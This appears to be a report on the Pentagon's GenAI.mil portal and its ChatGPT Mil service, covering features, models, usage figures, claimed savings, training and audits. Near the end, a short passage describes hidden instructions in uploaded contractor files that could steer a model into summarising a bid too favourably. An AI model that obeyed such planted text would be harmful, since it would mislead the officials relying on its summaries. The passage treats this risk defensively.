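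Projects keep the files and conversations for one piece of work together. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told DefenseScoop that projects suit jobs lasting months. A planner could come back in week six without uploading the files again, though an outdated file left in the project may still affect the answers. In the public ChatGPT, users can stop a project from drawing on conversations outside it. It is not known whether ChatGPT Mil has that setting, which would help a contracting officer keep two rivals' bids separate.

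Custom GPTs are assistants that users build for a recurring task by writing standing instructions and, often, attaching reference files. Users don't train a new model, because the existing one receives the saved instructions with each request. In his article for the department's news service, Lopez spelled the term out as custom "generative pretrained transformers", which is what the letters stand for but makes building one sound harder than it is. DefenseScoop's source gave travel forms and responses to contracting opportunities as examples of repeatable work. An assistant for travel forms could save a lot of typing, but a mistake in its instructions would be repeated on every form.

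The same source described an "Offline Search capability" with detailed citations. The name is confusing because the user is online. OpenAI sells a feature with nearly the same name to organizations with strict data rules, including some federal ones, and the military version is probably similar. According to OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, ChatGPT searches copies of web pages that OpenAI has already stored instead of the live web. This reduces the chance that a query reaches an outside search company, which matters because queries can reveal plans. For example, somebody who looks up crane capacity at a particular port may be planning to ship something heavy through it.

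The search uses copies of web pages that OpenAI has stored, so the results may be out of date. DefenseScoop's source said the search could be refreshed as new information emerged, but OpenAI promises no timetable for updating any particular page. Some pages are missing, and the results may not show when OpenAI copied a page. The company advises against using the feature for work that needs proof of what a page contained at a given moment. It also warns that stored pages may contain errors or malicious instructions. A travel clerk can therefore see from a citation where a hotel rate came from, but still has to check that the rate is current.

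### What the public version had

The public version of ChatGPT had features that ChatGPT Mil lacked. Some were minor, such as the personalized sticker packs OpenAI released on the day ChatGPT Mil opened. A more serious difference was ChatGPT Work, an agent that gathers information across a user's connected apps and files, which had been out since 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). By late August it could also complete tasks on websites where the user had an account. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) also describe voice conversations, plugins that connect ChatGPT to other software, and scheduled tasks that start when an email arrives.

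The Pentagon listed none of these for ChatGPT Mil. Some may have been included anyway, but a first version with fewer features would be normal for OpenAI's government products. OpenAI's separate version for agencies that need FedRAMP approval supports only the chat mode, according to the company's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*.

Adding such functions slowly makes sense for security, because each connection gives a malicious document another way to get data out. Until the Pentagon approves those connections, staff have to copy information between ChatGPT and their other systems by hand, which uses up some of the time the tool saves.

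### Which model it runs on

The model at launch was almost certainly GPT-5.4, although DefenseScoop's source called it "5.4 Terra". OpenAI used the name Terra for one of the three GPT-5.6 models, while AWS and others called the earlier model simply GPT-5.4.

The source also called GPT-5.6 Terra, the promised upgrade, OpenAI's latest frontier model. Terra belonged to OpenAI's latest series but was not the best model in it. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presented Sol as the flagship, Terra as the mid-range model for everyday work, and Luna as the fast, cheap option. Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the cost, so the upgrade would give staff roughly the performance that Amazon's commercial customers had been able to use since 1 June.

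| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's public products | ChatGPT Mil |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Not open |
| 31 August | No new model | Opens with GPT-5.4; GPT-5.6 Terra promised |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, for a limited set of organizations | No change announced |
| 7 October | GPT-6 in chat for paying users, with free users to follow | No change announced |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra in ChatGPT Work and Codex | No change announced |

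Even if ChatGPT Mil had opened with GPT-5.6 Terra, the model would already have been public for 53 days, past Hegseth's 30-day target. The difference may hardly matter for a routine memo, but it matters more for long documents and multi-step work, where a small early mistake can spoil the work that follows.

### Changes since the launch

Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon seems to have announced any addition to ChatGPT Mil by early December. GPT-5.6 Terra may have arrived without an announcement, since only people with access to the portal would see it. Officials have been more willing to publicize the portal's popularity, including a week with more than two million users (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

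In late November, OpenAI's government page listed the company's government products and their security approvals but left out ChatGPT Mil. It listed Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at Impact Level 5 through Amazon's government cloud. If the Pentagon wants Codex on GenAI.mil, some of the security work is already done.

ChatGPT Mil may lose custom GPTs, one of the four functions the Pentagon advertised. On 11 September, eleven days after the launch, OpenAI said it planned to retire them across its ChatGPT plans and move users to plugins. The notice does not mention ChatGPT Mil, and existing GPTs would keep working until a retirement date that could differ between plans. Plugins can combine saved instructions with connections to other apps, and each connection would probably need its own security review. A unit planning to build thirty custom GPTs would have reason to ask how long they will work.

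### A transport request

An OpenAI official suggested to Nextgov that logisticians at the combatant commands would be "a natural audience" for ChatGPT Mil. They could use it to reconcile supply and maintenance updates and to draft transportation requirements, though the official gave no worked example.

Suppose a logistician has to send generators from a depot to a port next Monday. The logistician uploads three files:

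- a supply list from this Monday, with 24 generators on hand at 1,900 kilograms each
- a maintenance update from Wednesday, with five of those 24 under repair and two of the five due back on Friday
- the unit's blank transport request

The instruction is to match the two lists by serial number, report every disagreement, and fill in the form for whatever can travel. A useful addition is to have the model leave a field blank if the files do not contain the answer, because models tend to fill gaps with plausible answers.

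The model should find that the supply list includes five broken generators as available. That leaves 19 that can certainly go, or 21 if the repair shop finishes on time. If each truck carries 20,000 kilograms, it can take ten generators, so 19 need two trucks and 21 need three. A good draft gives both numbers and explains that the third truck is needed only if Friday's repairs are finished on time. A draft that wrongly used the supply list's total of 24 would also call for three trucks, so a supervisor who checked only the number of trucks might miss the mistake.

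Then the logistician has to check it, starting with a call to the repair shop on Friday. The logistician also has to compare the serial numbers and the unit of weight with the original lists. One mistyped digit could put a broken generator on a truck. If the supply list is in pounds, all 21 generators weigh about 18,100 kilograms and fit on a single truck. Fuel left in the tanks might make the generators hazardous cargo, and the model couldn't learn about that from the three files.

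The form will probably require a contact's name and phone number, which the logistician should add afterward, outside the portal. Navy guidance prohibits personally identifiable and health information on GenAI.mil, according to Military Times, and so does the Marine Corps order. If the destination or the date is classified, the whole job should be done on another network. A person still has to approve and submit the request, because the Pentagon has not said that ChatGPT Mil can send anything to a transport system.

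A careful clerk could match 24 generators by hand in a few minutes, and checking the model's work might take just as long. The model would save far more time with 2,400 items, but nobody would read every line, so it would be sensible to check the totals with a spreadsheet formula and compare a sample of the items with the originals.

If the unit sends a shipment every week, a project can store the records and a custom GPT can store the form, the matching instructions and the truck limit. Someone then has to remember to lower the limit when the unit gets smaller trucks.

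### Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok

The Pentagon calls the supplier of Grok for Government "Starshield AI". Elon Musk merged xAI, which made Grok, with SpaceX earlier in the year, and news reports credit the product to SpaceX, SpaceXAI or xAI. The Pentagon emphasized Grok's three reasoning modes, Auto, Fast and Expert. Presumably Fast gives a quick answer, Expert takes longer and uses more computing, and Auto chooses between them.

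| | Gemini for Government | ChatGPT Mil | Grok for Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and long jobs | Answers questions from uploaded files | Files and projects | Workspaces and projects |
| Reusable help | Agents that staff describe in ordinary language | Custom GPTs | "Playbooks" |
| Web information | Google Search | Offline Search, with citations | Not mentioned at launch |
| Examples of use | Extracting key terms from statements of work | Planning, policy, logistics, administration | Market research for buyers, supply chains |

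As described, the three overlap heavily. All of them can work with a user's documents and save a procedure for reuse, and a logistician could try the generator request in any of them. They differ most clearly in how they get information from the web. When Grok opened, the Pentagon did not repeat its December promise of real-time information from X.

A defense official told Nextgov that they personally preferred Gemini for searching and for pulling material from particular sources, and ChatGPT for "text-based work". That is a reasonable starting point, given that Google runs a search engine, but it is one person's preference. The official did not compare Grok with either, and the Pentagon has not published a test of the three on its own work. The December complaint about Gemini's web sources also gives some reason to doubt the official's preference for using it to search.

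Lopez presented the choice as a chance to get "a first, second and third opinion". This can help when the answers differ, because the user then knows what to check. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models may all be relying on the same faulty information. If the supply list wrongly counts 24 working generators and nobody uploads the maintenance update, all three models will probably answer 24.

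### The case for several suppliers

Besides giving users a choice, the Pentagon wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock", an official told DefenseScoop. This happens when a customer depends so heavily on one supplier that leaving becomes too expensive. With three suppliers, the Pentagon can keep working if one service fails or one company raises its prices. It can also drop a company more easily after a dispute, as it did with Anthropic over the military uses of Claude.

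Competition may already be holding prices down. In late November, OpenAI's government page offered agencies ChatGPT with no license fee and half off eligible usage under a new multi-year agreement. The offer is for government organizations in general, and OpenAI has not said whether it covers GenAI.mil.

The Pentagon went too far when it said in the Grok release that adding a third service was "eliminating vendor lock". Staff can easily switch chatbots to draft an email, but moving a year of work is much harder. Custom GPTs and Grok playbooks are different tools, and a project's files in one service will not automatically appear in another. The more units build inside a product, the more they depend on its maker, and OpenAI's plan to retire custom GPTs illustrates the risk. Units could protect themselves by keeping the instructions and reference files in ordinary documents outside the portal.

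### Combat and human judgment

Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov, on background, that they did not want to use GenAI.mil's models for combat. The Pentagon is testing and buying other tools for that. OpenAI has also argued that ChatGPT is a poor fit for combat because it needs a network connection and a lot of computing power. That argument is fair for a soldier in a trench but weaker for a headquarters, where officers plan the fighting and usually have a connection.

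No published ban appears to back up the officials' statement. The Pentagon's release allows "planning" without specifying what kind. When NOTUS asked about military planning, intelligence analysis, targeting and weapons-related work, a Pentagon official addressed only data security, replying that the tools on GenAI.mil were certified for controlled unclassified information at Impact Level 5.

The ban on classified information probably keeps out most combat work, because targets and plans for current operations are usually classified. The Pentagon has separate agreements for AI on classified networks, where it says it intends to support commanders' decisions. But the ban depends on how secret the information is, whatever the work is for. A schedule for ammunition trucks may be unclassified and still support a battle. Before ChatGPT arrived on GenAI.mil, the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had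 already used the platform to write a complete operations order for an exercise, Military Times reported. Staff officers write the same kind of order for real operations.

OpenAI's Joe Larson has publicly promised "meaningful human judgment" and accountability for high-stakes decisions. He did not define either term, and OpenAI has not described anything in ChatGPT Mil that makes users review an answer before acting on it, so for now that judgment depends on the individual user. The Marine Corps is clearer about accountability, since its January message makes Marines answerable for anything they produce on the portal.

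## How much GenAI.mil is used, and what that shows

More than half of the Defense Department's staff had used GenAI.mil by late September 2026, and about one in six seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. James Mazol, the deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told a conference on 22 September that 1.7 million of the department's three million people had used the portal and that about half a million were "power users", as Harper reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (2026).

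Officials have given a new figure almost every month since the launch, but they have not always counted the same thing. The April figure below comes from Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*. The May figure comes from a Pentagon LinkedIn post, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026).

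| Date | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 | AI users in the department before GenAI.mil | DefenseScoop |
| 2 February 2026 | 1.1 million | Unique users to date | DefenseScoop |
| 23 April | More than 1.2 million | "Discrete users" | DefenseScoop |
| 22 May | 1.3 million | Users, with no period given | CDO Magazine |
| 12 June | 1.5 million | People "using AI every day" | DefenseScoop |
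| 23 June | Over 1.6 million | Staff who "have used" the portal | CDAO |
| 2 July | Almost 1.7 million | Users, with no period given | Kelley |
| 31 August | More than 1.7 million | Unique users since launch | MeriTalk |
| 22 September | 1.7 million | Staff who "have used" the portal | Harper |
| 22 September | About 500,000 | People who seem to use AI "pretty much every day" | Harper |
| 24 September | More than 2 million | Users in one week | Graham |

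A count of unique users includes each person once, however often they come back, so it can only go up. Someone who opened the site in December to check whether the pop-up was a hoax and never returned still counts.

The figure of 80,000 users is a doubtful baseline for measuring GenAI.mil's growth. Emil Michael gave it as the number of AI users in December 2025, but Mazol used the same number for the start of the second Trump administration, in January 2025, and linked it to "homebrew" models from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. It also matches the count for NIPRGPT's first three months, in 2024, so it may have been more than a year out of date when GenAI.mil opened. GenAI.mil has reached about 2.4 times as many people as NIPRGPT did in total, which is a good result but far below the twentyfold growth implied by the official comparison.

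The last row is hard to reconcile with the others. Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, apparently reported more than two million users in a single week, a day or so after Mazol gave 1.7 million as the number who had ever used the portal. Mazol's total may have been out of date, because officials had been giving the same number since early July. Stanley's figure may count a person once for each product they opened, or it may be a running total that passed two million that week. Until the Pentagon explains how it got Stanley's figure, the figure is a poor guide to weekly use.

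None of these figures separates ChatGPT Mil from the other products. The figures up to 31 August describe use of Google's tools. Three weeks later Mazol was still giving a figure of 1.7 million users, so by that count ChatGPT and Grok had not brought in many new people. They may have led existing users to do more, or just given them a different chatbot for the same work.

### Testing the daily-use claim

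Michael's "every day" in June was probably a slip. His figure of 1.5 million falls between the running totals for May and late June, so he seems to have described everyone who had ever used the portal as a daily user. The Next Web then reported "1.5 million daily users" as fact.

According to the LinkedIn post, 1.3 million users had sent more than 57 million prompts, or requests typed into the chat. That is an average of about 44 per user in the 164 days between the launch and 22 May, or one every 3.7 days.

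That average slightly understates use, because people who joined in April had less time to send prompts. The correction is small, since 1.1 million of the 1.3 million had joined by 2 February. If the total grew steadily between the published figures, and each person counts only from the day they joined, the average rises to one prompt per person every 2.8 days, or about one every two working days.

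The same numbers also give a maximum for daily use. The period had about 115 working days, so staff sent roughly 500,000 prompts on an average working day. That would mean at most 500,000 daily users, if each sent only one prompt. The LinkedIn figures may have been a few weeks old when CDO Magazine repeated them, which would raise the maximum to about 600,000 at most. If people typically sent five prompts a day, the number of daily users was closer to 100,000.

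The post listed more than 870,000 sessions with AI agents separately, and the 57 million prompts may not include those from these sessions. At ten prompts a session, they would add about 15% to the total, which is not enough to support the claim.

Mazol's figure of half a million is much more believable than Michael's 1.5 million, but it still implies a big increase in use since the spring. If half a million people each sent five prompts every working day in September, the portal was handling 2.5 million prompts a day, five times the average up to May. That is possible, since the portal had gained users and products. But Mazol spoke of people who "seem to be" using AI almost every day, and gave no threshold for a power user.

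An average also shows little about how use is distributed. If 100,000 heavy users had sent 400 prompts each, the other 1.2 million people would have sent about 14 each in five months, which is closer to trying a tool than to working with it. The number of prompts is also a poor measure of work, because one person may type "make this shorter" six times while another uploads forty pages and gets everything needed from a single request.

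The figures for agents need the same caution. Glassman said in April that staff had built 100,000 of them in two weeks, although the tool for building them had been out since 10 March, according to MeriTalk. By late June the CDAO was counting "hundreds of thousands". Even with only 100,000 agents, 870,000 sessions would average fewer than nine per agent. Many agents were probably experiments that their makers opened a few times and then stopped using.

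### Why people log in

Michael attributed the growth to staff already using AI at home and knowing what it could do, so the department "just put it in front of them". That explains part of the growth, but Hegseth had also told everyone to log in, and the Navy had made the portal mandatory. Glassman told DefenseScoop that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil. Some of the 1.7 million people therefore used it because they were told to, and nobody outside the Pentagon can tell how many.

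Staff shortages also played a part. Glassman said that the department had lost "some really, really good people" through its deferred resignation program, while the war with Iran had added to the work of those who stayed. An office that has lost staff may use a chatbot because it is good or because too few people are left to do the work.

He did not expect everybody to use the portal, because the department employs many mechanics and other people who don't work at a desk. He called the user count an "interesting indicator" but cared more about how much time the portal saved. Time saved is the better measure, but the Pentagon has published much less about it.

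Heavy use also requires more computing power. At the conference where Mazol gave the September figures, Stanley said that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity". He thought computing power would be hard to get for industry as well as the military. He wanted the department to match the size of the model to the job, so that it would spend less on running them. An office that measures its success by its number of users has little reason to check whether a smaller model could handle tasks like rewriting emails.

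### The claimed savings

In the most impressive example, the XVIII Airborne Corps reportedly wrote its operations order for an exercise in six weeks instead of the usual six to nine months, which would be a saving of roughly 80%. But that baseline is so wide that it looks more like an experienced officer's estimate than a measurement, and exercises differ in size. It is also unclear whether anyone compared the order's quality with that of earlier ones.

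The corps also had help that most units lack. The CDAO's GenAI.mil Task Force places technical experts in operational units and has worked with the corps (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*). If those experts worked on the order, some of the saving is due to them, and a battalion with the same software but no expert might save far less.

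Michael gave the example of a report to Congress that would take five hours to draft instead of 200. He spoke as an imagined employee who loads "all the papers" into the tool, and he didn't identify a report, so the example may have been hypothetical. The comparison also depends on what the 200 hours included. A model can draft quickly from a pile of papers, but somebody still has to collect the papers, check the numbers and get other offices to agree to the text.

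Congress required about 1,400 such reports from the department in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to Fortune (2026), which cites the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the agency that audits the government for Congress. If each of the 1,400 took 195 fewer hours, the department would save 273,000 hours a year, about the work of 137 full-time employees. That would be useful but small for a workforce of three million. To make a significant difference, the department would also need to save time on thousands of more ordinary tasks.

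Glassman was referring to an actual report, though he did not name it either. The team responsible was short of people, and he told them to use GenAI.mil and do their best. About a week later they told him it was the best report they had written in five years. This is the only prominent example that includes any judgment of quality, and that judgment comes from the people who wrote the report. Nobody in Congress can compare the report with the previous four because Glassman did not identify it.

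Congress uses these reports to supervise the department, so a confidently stated mistake in one could mislead lawmakers. According to Hale (2026), in *‘Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'*, staff are expected to review what the AI writes before they submit it. But a team that turned to AI because it was short of people may not have time for a proper review.

The CDAO has made the broadest claim, that staff are "cutting many tasks from months to days", in an announcement that named no tasks and described no measurements.

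All of these claims date from before ChatGPT Mil opened, so anything they show is about Gemini. No comparable figure for ChatGPT Mil seems to have appeared by early December.

Glassman doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, and compared the problem to measuring the time people saved by moving from typewriters to Microsoft Word. The total is hard to measure because small savings are scattered across millions of tasks, but it would be easy to test one task. The Pentagon could give forty contracting officers the same file, let half of them use the portal, and record the time each one takes, including corrections. Other officers could grade the results without knowing who had used AI. No controlled study of GenAI.mil appears to be public, but the department may have better evidence than it has published, because Hegseth ordered the CDAO in January to measure how AI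 systems affect people's work.

### Training

The Pentagon usually answers worries about misuse by pointing to training. Michael said in June that 50,000 people had signed up to learn about the technology and that there was still a waiting list. He offered this as a sign of enthusiasm, and it is one, but 50,000 is about 3% of the 1.5 million users he claimed in the same speech. Others may have learned from their units or from online material, so 3% is not the share of users with any training. Still, a waiting list six months after the launch means that people were getting access to the tool faster than they were getting training.

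*Military Implications in the Age of AI* (2025), an article published the month GenAI.mil opened, had predicted something like this. It argued that AI was advancing faster than the military could train people at scale, and that most of the training was about what AI can do for people. It asked what would keep people from relying on AI when a problem needed human judgment. A course on writing better prompts does not address that risk. A clerk also needs practice finding errors in fluent drafts, preferably errors that the instructor has planted.

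The task force, led by Army Captain Ryan Hetrick and Air Force Captain Anthony McHugh, takes a more hands-on approach. It has worked with the 82nd Airborne Division as well as the XVIII Airborne Corps. An expert who sits with a unit can see which jobs suit a model and notice when people have stopped checking its output, but the department has far more units than experts. The head of AI for the Marine Corps said in July that training, engaged leaders and practical examples would decide how much further the portal spreads, according to MeriTalk.

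### What experts worry about

Caleb Withers, who studies technology and national security at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned in February that AI systems "can be quite unreliable or fail" and that users may trust them too much. He still expected the tools to help with research, wargaming and paperwork, and did not oppose the project, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The two risks compound each other, because a user who has seen a model give thirty correct answers may not bother to check the thirty-first, which could be wrong.

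When errors came up at the Hudson Institute, Michael replied that there is "risk in everything" and that GenAI.mil has guardrails and clear written policies. He compared it to a web browser, which staff can also use to look up things the department forbids. The comparison works for deliberate misuse but is much less helpful for false answers, which staff can get even when they follow the rules. A browser takes the user to a page that somebody else wrote, while a model writes a new answer that may have no identifiable source.

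Michael also said the portal was for "the average employee", not for people fighting a war in Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East. Most requests therefore have lower stakes, though this is less true of work like the corps order.

Disclosure is a separate problem. Gregory Touhill, a retired Air Force general who directs cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, warned against putting information into a system that wasn't designed to hold it, because there is no way to "back away and wipe it clean". Touhill supports wider access to AI and is helping the Pentagon develop ways to manage its risks. An approved portal reduces this risk for sensitive unclassified material, but somebody could still paste classified text into a system that isn't approved for it.

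Harmless facts can also add up to a sensitive one. Suppose a unit's files include an order for cold-weather boots, a list of canceled leave and a booking for a charter flight. Each is routine, but together they may reveal where the unit is going and when. The executive order on classified information allows officials to classify such a combination even when every part is unclassified. People have always been able to combine files like these, but a model can do it in seconds for someone who only wanted a summary. The ban on entering classified information is of limited use here, because the user never enters any. Instead, the user has to notice that the model's answer is sensitive. Officials do not appear to have explained publicly how the portal deals with this.

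Hidden instructions in uploaded files are another risk, because a model may mistake them for the user's own. Even if no data is stolen, hidden text in a bid could lead the model to give the contracting officer an overly favorable summary of it.

Staff had uploaded more than 6.9 million documents by May, according to CDO Magazine, and some of them presumably came from contractors and other outsiders. Developers can train models to ignore instructions planted in files and can scan files for suspicious text, but neither method is completely reliable. The Pentagon cites its guardrails and the portal's security certification, but has not said how well either works against this kind of attack. For important decisions, the safest protection is to have a person read the original document.

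These warnings apply to ChatGPT Mil as much as to Gemini, since every large language model can make things up or misread a file. The two may make these errors at different rates on military work, but the Pentagon has published no error rates for either.

### Audits and oversight

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October, is the most thorough outside review of the Pentagon's AI safeguards. It covers the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February, including systems that recognize targets. A Senate committee requested the review in a 2024 report, before GenAI.mil existed. The review is therefore evidence about the department that runs the portal, not a test of the portal or ChatGPT Mil.

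The review concerns "Responsible AI", the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The CDAO leads it, and a working council is supposed to help parts of the department solve problems together. That council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped with. The council resumed meeting but still had no charter.

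Staffing was worse. Oliverio reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that the CDAO had filled three of its ten authorized Responsible AI positions as of February 2026. The Pentagon announced that same month that GenAI.mil had passed a million users. The responsible division is supposed to build trust through "rigorous assessment, test and evaluation, and monitoring", which could show whether the time savings are real and the answers accurate. Other offices also do some testing, so the three staff were not doing all of it.

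GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), respondents for four projects said that none of the project's requirements matched the Responsible AI principles, and respondents for three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output. Ten projects are too few to show how common such gaps are, but the uncertainty about monitoring is worrying because a model that passed its tests at launch can behave differently after an update.

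The Pentagon's definition of "responsible" AI has also changed. GAO noted that under Hegseth's January strategy, Responsible AI includes using models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. This principle was behind the dispute with Anthropic and has little to do with whether a model's answers are correct.

GAO recommended that the CDAO define the council's duties and how often it meets, and that it address the staff shortage. The department agreed to both. A month later it renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, according to Soldier Systems (2026). Stanley said the office had "moved beyond experimental prototypes". The recommendations presumably still apply to the renamed office.

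The department's inspector general has been concerned about the same office for longer. In November 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the CDAO needed to do more to govern AI effectively. The problem seemed important enough that the inspectors limited their evaluation to strategy and policy, and put off their questions about how the office bought and developed AI products. On 29 June 2026 they announced a follow-up to that evaluation and four others in the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026). The announcement does not mention GenAI.mil, though the inspectors may change the scope as they go. Two of the five earlier reports are classified, so some of the findings may stay secret.

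There seem to have been no public reports by early December of a data leak through GenAI.mil, or of harm caused by a wrong answer there. For ChatGPT Mil, that covers only three months. The lack of reports is mildly reassuring about large leaks, which are difficult to keep quiet, but it is very little evidence about ordinary errors. Someone who finds a wrong figure in a memo may just correct it without learning that a model wrote it.
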